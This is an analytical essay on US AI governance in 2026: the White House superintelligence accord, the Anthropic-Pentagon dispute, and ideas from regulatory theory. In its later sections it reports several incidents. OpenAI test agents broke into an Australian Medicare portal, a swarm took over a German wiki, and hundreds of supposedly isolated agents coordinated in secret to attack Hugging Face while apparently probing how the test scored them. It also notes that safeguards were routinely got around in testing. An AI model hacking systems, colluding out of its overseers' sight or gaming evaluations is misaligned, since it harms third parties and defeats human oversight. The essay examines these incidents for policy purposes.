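The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. Six executives signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the European code, so a general dislike of commitments does not explain why they did not sign the accord. Meta had refused to sign the European code but signed the accord, which carries no fines.

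National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
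- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The controls must cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must prevent models from hacking into other systems. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord covers AI development and does not address autonomous weapons or surveillance, the subjects of the February dispute.

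The article makes a fair case that a duty to have working controls and let an outsider test them should outlast a detailed technical rule. But it also notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no required method, and no duty to publish what they find. The accord also gives the board committee no instructions for dealing with a serious problem.

Financial auditing had the same weakness. American companies paid their own auditors, and the profession largely policed itself until the Enron scandal, after which Congress created a public board to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will do this for AI. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces come from people who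 sell audits and would profit from a market that favours established firms. Their point is still sound, and it matches Charlie Bullock's worry that auditors would compete to be the least bothersome. Companies need not publish the audit report, so outsiders could not tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

### Who oversees the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, they have 120 days to report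 on AI's risks and opportunities, so their report would be due around the beginning of February 2027.

Nothing released at the time gave the force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton's background could help. He has pointed to finance as a model, where regulators worked with the industry to decide how to measure risk. But some of the people involved are close to the companies they are meant to watch. Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, also advises Trump on AI, as ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes. When Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, Trump lobbied the board to take him back, and it did.

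Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty. National Law Review concludes that breaking it has no legal consequence, which may be slightly too strong. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk FTC action. Anthropic also filed in June to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. These laws punish lying about the controls but don't require a company to have any.

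Research on the shadow of hierarchy suggests that voluntary rules work better when companies expect legislation if the rules fail. In September the White House gave companies little reason to expect legislation. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Trump had ruled out federal regulation, even though some industry leaders were asking for it, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The deal's text allows that its measures might one day become law, but Trump, who signed it, did not want them to.

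The threat of legislation grew after the Democrats won Congress in November. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Leadership Now Project, a business group, has asked for the government to have the authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. A company that wants to argue against a new statute in 2027 will need to show that the voluntary system works.

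### Progress by December

Task force officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In its statement, the White House announced no completed audit and named no auditor. Some signatories already had internal safety teams and outside testers before September, so a company may be able to meet some of the December requirements by renaming existing arrangements.

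Oddly, the companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors hired this early may help write the standards, which could improve them, but they would then be judging rules they helped design. The White House called them "minimum internal standards", so each company may end up with its own, and auditors would then test each company only against rules it wrote itself, as with the frameworks under California's SB 53.

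### The order and the accord compared

| | Export order of 12 June | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Took effect the same day and ended after 18 days | First deadlines fall 93 days after signing |
| Evidence required | No public finding | An auditor's assessment, which can stay private |
| Reasons given | National security | Confidence that advanced models work safely and as intended |
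| Possibility of appeal | Limited review inside the department or in court | Nothing for a company to appeal, and no complaints procedure for anyone else |

Anthropic would have had more trouble fighting the export order in court than it had fighting the Pentagon. Judge Lin set aside one of the Pentagon's designations partly because the department had not followed the rules for agency decisions or justified its choice. Congress exempted export controls from most of those rules, including the usual right to judicial review. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or that the statute did not cover the order, but a judge would have had less reason to examine the evidence.

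A court might also have ruled too late to matter. Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, and the export order lasted only 18 days. A company in that position is usually better off negotiating, which gives officials considerable power to extract promises that no judge reviews. Officials do sometimes need to act quickly, since a model that can break into power stations could do great damage before a court rules. They can act first and give reasons shortly afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

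The accord has the opposite defect. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a new model attacks outside systems during tests. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company deals with the problem, but the accord sets no deadline, does not make the company delay the release, and does not require anyone to tell the government. If officials found out anyway and the company refused to delay the release, the officials would have to fall back on an order like the one in June.

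## The arguments from legitimacy, accountability and knowledge

Officials issued the June export order alone, while the companies largely supervise themselves under the September accord. In 2026 many writers argued about whether officials or companies should have the final say, mostly in response to the Anthropic dispute. Their arguments concern who has the right to decide for everyone, who is accountable for bad decisions, and who knows enough to decide well.

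### Elected leaders and unelected executives

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, made the best-known democratic argument for the Pentagon. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as wanting these decisions to stay "in the hands of the people". He assumes that only elected leaders may decide how a country uses force, and that a supplier who attaches conditions to military technology takes over part of that decision. He concludes that anyone who wants defence companies to go "beyond the law" in choosing customers wants a "corporatocracy". An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argues from precedent that private industry also supplied radar, jet engines and GPS, none of which came with "corporate veto power over military use".

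Wiblin (2026), who defends Anthropic, reports Luckey's subtler argument that even a clause against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that can enforce the clause gets a say in those decisions, which look like government policy. Anthropic's limit on "mass" surveillance also required someone to decide what counted as "mass", because Anthropic left the term undefined.

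However, Luckey weakened his own case when he said that someone "probably could have gotten something equivalent to those policies" by negotiating more tactfully, as quoted in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). If a politer company could have gotten much the same limits, the limits can hardly be incompatible with democracy. The precedent of radar and jet engines is also weak support, because it shows what suppliers have usually agreed to rather than what they owe the government.

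### Refusing to sell and deciding for others

Wiblin replies that a company that declines to sell is deciding only about its own conduct. He associates offers that nobody is allowed to refuse with undemocratic countries such as China and North Korea.

One way to tell a right to refuse from a right to decide how others act is to ask whether the limit still applies after the buyer goes elsewhere. Anthropic's two limits stopped applying once the Pentagon moved its work to other models. By contrast, Hegseth's order to military contractors restricted whom companies outside the dispute could do business with.

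A supplier's refusal comes closer to deciding for others when the buyer has no substitute, or when the supplier withdraws a service already in use, as SpaceX reportedly did near Kherson. Anthropic was the Pentagon's only frontier supplier on classified networks in February, so its refusal had some of this effect. But Wiblin notes that Anthropic's contract did not allow it to cut off the military suddenly.

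Luckey also applies his argument to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. He thinks such refusals would give technology executives "more foreign policy power than the president". Google's case doesn't support this, because Palantir took over much of the work.

Some of Anthropic's defenders come from the political right or the security services. Dean Ball, a Republican who once advised Trump on AI, called the Pentagon's treatment of the company a "death rattle of the old republic", according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of former national-security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the company's case, Foretek (2026) reports. They and other supporters argued in part that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. This argument is about consequences, so it would fail if suppliers' limits slowed the military down.

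### Lawful uses and authorised uses

The Pentagon's defenders also argue that "any lawful use" already gives the public enough protection. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* points out that the government considers mass surveillance of Americans illegal, and concludes that Anthropic already had the protection it wanted. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amodei answered that existing surveillance laws do not account for what AI can do.

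A practice may be lawful because legislators approved it or because they never considered it, and only approval gives it a democratic mandate. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, says that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed large-scale AI analysis of Americans' personal data. He thinks such analysis conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, and he doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish civilians from military targets well enough to comply with the law of war. If he is right, the two disputed uses may be unlawful, but a clause that permits lawful uses leaves the first judgment on that to the Pentagon's own lawyers.

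Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans who backed AI companies' limits on military use outnumbered those who would let the military use the tools as it likes by nearly two to one. A poll gives Anthropic no authority, and answers to such questions often depend on the wording. But the result is some evidence against the claim that the Pentagon was carrying out the public's wishes while Anthropic ignored them.

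The elected government was also divided. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations reports that four senators, the leading Republicans and Democrats on the armed services committee and on defence spending, wrote to both sides before the February deadline asking them to extend the talks (*Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). The executive branch went ahead anyway. Gruber (2026), a technology writer who thinks elected leaders should set defence policy, remarked that Congress was absent from the dispute. The argument that elected leaders should decide supports the defence secretary's decision less strongly when legislators have not voted on the question and some of the most senior ones have asked him to wait.

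American elections also give the government no mandate from foreigners, who cannot vote in them. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of people abroad. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so Anthropic and the Pentagon mostly agreed on this question, and the people affected were not party to either agreement.

### The argument from power

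Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, made a different case for the Pentagon, and Gruber quotes it. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argues that if the comparison is right, a company that builds advanced AI is acquiring power that could rival the military's, and no state will let it set terms. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subservient position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

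Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from predicting what a powerful state will do to recommending that people accept it. He adds that a government worried about private power would have acted against every frontier developer, whereas this one offered looser terms to Anthropic's rivals. By early December, neither of Thompson's outcomes had happened. Anthropic had kept its limits and its chief executive, and its sales had grown. Thompson can answer that current models are not yet powerful enough to test his claim, as he conceded at the time. But then his argument better supports a law for all developers of future models than punishing one developer over a contract.

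The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* also uses Amodei's own warnings against him. It asks what moral high ground he can claim while racing to build a technology that he thinks has a 25 per cent chance of destroying humanity. This is a better argument against relying on Anthropic as a permanent guardian of the public than against his limits on military use, because the company has already decided that competition justifies taking a very large risk. It doesn't show that those limits were wrong, since an inconsistent person can still be right about surveillance.

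### Critics of both sides

Several writers would give the final decision to neither the Pentagon nor the AI companies. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, think the Pentagon should make itself as effective as the law allows and that companies will take moral positions partly to win customers. They expect neither to look after the public, so they want Congress to restrict unacceptable military uses and protect suppliers from coercion. Duffy complains that "some men in a room" are setting terms for AI in warfare that will last only until the politics change. Rosen adds that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on their safeguards in a hurry and without congressional oversight.

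These critics have the best account of who ought to decide, but they have less to offer for the period before Congress acts. Congress had still not passed the limits on military AI by early December, nine months after Sanders and Schneier wrote. In the meantime, a supplier's refusal was one of the few limits that did not depend on the Pentagon's consent. Sanders and Schneier thought losing a supplier would matter little, because users prefer the best model to its rivals only about six times in ten. But the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, so suppliers had more influence than that figure suggests.

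### Who can penalise a bad decision

People who make the democratic argument usually add that officials answer to voters and contractors do not. This is true, but elections are an imprecise check because voters judge a government on everything it has done. They also can't vote on Hegseth, whom the president appointed, or vote again on Trump, whom the Constitution bars from another term. Shareholders can replace a company's managers, but they gain from haste as long as other people bear most of the risk. Every check also depends on someone finding out what happened.

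During an internal test in June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

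Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. The breach took place early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California). OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later. The company first told someone in Australia 29 days after that, on 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, so the company accounts for 83 days of the delay and the government for nine.

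| Possible check | What it can do | What it did about the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Replace a government at the next election | Learned of the breach in late September |
| Courts | Impose penalties if someone brings a case | Heard no prosecution |
| Legislature | Question witnesses, obtain government papers and change the law | Questioned OpenAI on 6 October and received the emails on 23 November |
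| Shareholders | Replace managers or sell their shares | No reported action |
| Staff | Object, resign or warn outsiders | No reported warning |
| Customers | Buy from someone else | No reported boycott |

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about the breach before the company sent its email, so only its staff could have acted earlier. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, accepted at the parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards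 and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

The government also had reasons to keep information private. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, and the government has not released its full review of the incident. But a senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages of officials' messages, including evidence of their own delays. No similar set of OpenAI's internal messages has been released, and Altman declined to appear at the hearing (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). A legislature can usually get more information from its own government than from a foreign company, which supports the claim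 that public bodies are easier to hold to account.

The courts have not been involved so far. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no law, and the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim was a government agency, so the state could presumably have made that report itself.

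On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Officials are also considering a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. Companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties.

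That combination makes sense given how unlikely discovery was. Suppose reporting an incident does a company 1 unit of harm, through embarrassment and repairs, and outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in 20. A company that cares only about its own interests will stay silent unless being caught would do it more than 20 units of harm in total. Protecting companies that report promptly reduces the harm they suffer from reporting, so the penalty for silence can be smaller. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said that a legal standard would set clear expectations, whereas the company had been trying to devise one for its own "voluntary actions" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

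### What developers know about their own models

Developers claim a role in setting limits because they understand their models better than anyone else. They have the training records, the test results and the engineers. But they lose money when they report a danger that delays a product, so they have a reason to describe their models favourably. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also showed that a developer may not know what its own agents are doing.

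OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face. The platform disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, according to its technical report, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

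OpenAI's records contained evidence of the Medicare breach, but the company found it only when it searched them after the Hugging Face attack a month later. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. At that rate, a year of searching would cost more than $180 million. Few regulators could afford to duplicate such a search, but they could require the developer to do it and check a sample.

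OpenAI was not candid about a separate incident earlier in 2026, when a swarm of its agents took over a communally edited German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters published the story, for which unnamed employees acknowledged having known about it for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company then conceded that such incidents needed more transparency. No regulator had disclosed the incident before the press and OpenAI's own staff did.

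Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and that it alerted the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. Anthropic testified that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach in Australia. These statements may well be accurate, but outsiders can't confirm them without access to the companies' records.

### What a state can find out for itself

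Governments can acquire some of this knowledge. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired researchers to test frontier models. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. They found that known techniques could routinely get around the built-in safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the work was getting harder. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later.

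A developer's customers could not easily have measured that difference, and the developer would have had an interest in exaggerating it. The institute's results are therefore evidence against the claim that only companies can understand the models. But the institute has depended on developers granting access voluntarily, and a test before release provides little information about agents that escape during a company's internal research.

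Expertise also has to reach the officials who need it. Australia had an AI Safety Institute in September, but the institute did not learn of the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email, when a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved it. Under the November plan, the institute will assess models independently. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people with the skills to do this would come from.

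### Regulatory capture

Even a knowledgeable regulator may be subject to regulatory capture, in which it comes to act for the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His reasoning depends on a rule's costs and benefits being unevenly spread. For example, a safety rule might cost each of five developers $20 million and benefit 30 million people by $10 each. The public should want this rule, since its total benefit is $300 million and its total cost is $100 million. But each developer would gain from spending up to $20 million to defeat it, while hardly anyone would spend much time defending a $10 benefit.

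Capture can also happen without lobbying. Regulators rely on the industry for information and hire from it, and their staff may hope to work there later. A government may also want the industry's investment. Australia is keen to attract American AI companies, which could make its new regulator reluctant to impose a large fine.

Critics of the European code also suspected capture when developers got separate workshops with its drafters. But close contact is only weak evidence of capture, because a regulator has to talk to companies to learn from them. A rule that changed at a company's request and left the public worse off would be stronger evidence. The risk of capture is also a poor argument for letting companies set their own limits, since that gives them all the influence they would have over a captured regulator.

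### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should be ready both to trust companies and to punish them. They recommended that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate only if a company does not cooperate, first to warnings, then civil fines, criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking its licence. If the company reforms, the regulator returns to persuasion. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion.

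The severe penalties at the top make persuasion more effective, much as the shadow of hierarchy does for voluntary agreements. The intermediate penalties matter because a regulator may not dare to use a very severe one. Suppose a developer saves 10 units by ignoring a safety problem. A ban on its model would cost it 100, but the regulator would impose the ban only one time in 20, because it would also hurt the model's users. The expected penalty is 5, so the developer ignores the problem. A fine of 20 that the regulator would impose three times in four has an expected cost of 15, which is more than the developer saves by ignoring the problem.

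Europe's system comes closest to this design. The AI Office held informal talks for a year, then sent formal requests for information, and can now move to fines or withdrawal from the market. The American export order went almost directly to the harshest step, with no public warning. The White House accord relies on persuasion, with no penalties if that fails. A regulator can reasonably skip the lower steps when a single failure could be catastrophic.

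Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that companies would capture a regulator that cooperates with them. They proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. Civil society groups commented on the European code but had no comparable role. AI companies would object that sharing security information widely could help attackers, so such groups might need to accept confidentiality rules.

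A regulator of civilian AI can negotiate first and impose limits later, so it largely avoids having to choose between the two. That still leaves open who writes the rule. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer chooses its own level of risk, and even the strictest enforcement only holds it to that level.

### When the state is the user

The theory of responsive regulation fits military AI badly because it assumes that the regulator wants companies to obey a rule that protects the public. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved from talks to a deadline and then to exclusion, much as a responsive regulator might. But it did so to remove a limit on its own conduct, so more credible sanctions made that limit weaker.

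A supplier that tried the same method on the Pentagon would have very few steps available. Duffy observes that OpenAI can enforce its contract with the government only by walking away. Leaving does a supplier so much harm that the Pentagon can expect it to overlook all but the worst breaches. Technical safeguards such as OpenAI's can block some forbidden requests, but they don't penalize an official who keeps trying.

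Another public body would have to escalate. Congress can ask questions, require reports, withhold money for a particular weapon and, finally, ban it. Toh notes that it has already taken a small step by requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver of its safeguards for developing autonomous weapons and to explain why and for how long. He also wants legislators to ask how the military used AI in Venezuela and Iran. They would need technical staff with security clearances who do not report to the defense secretary to judge the answers. Britain's institute shows that a government can build such a team, but it tests models that companies want to sell, while the Pentagon would have to give outsiders access to systems it is already using in a war.
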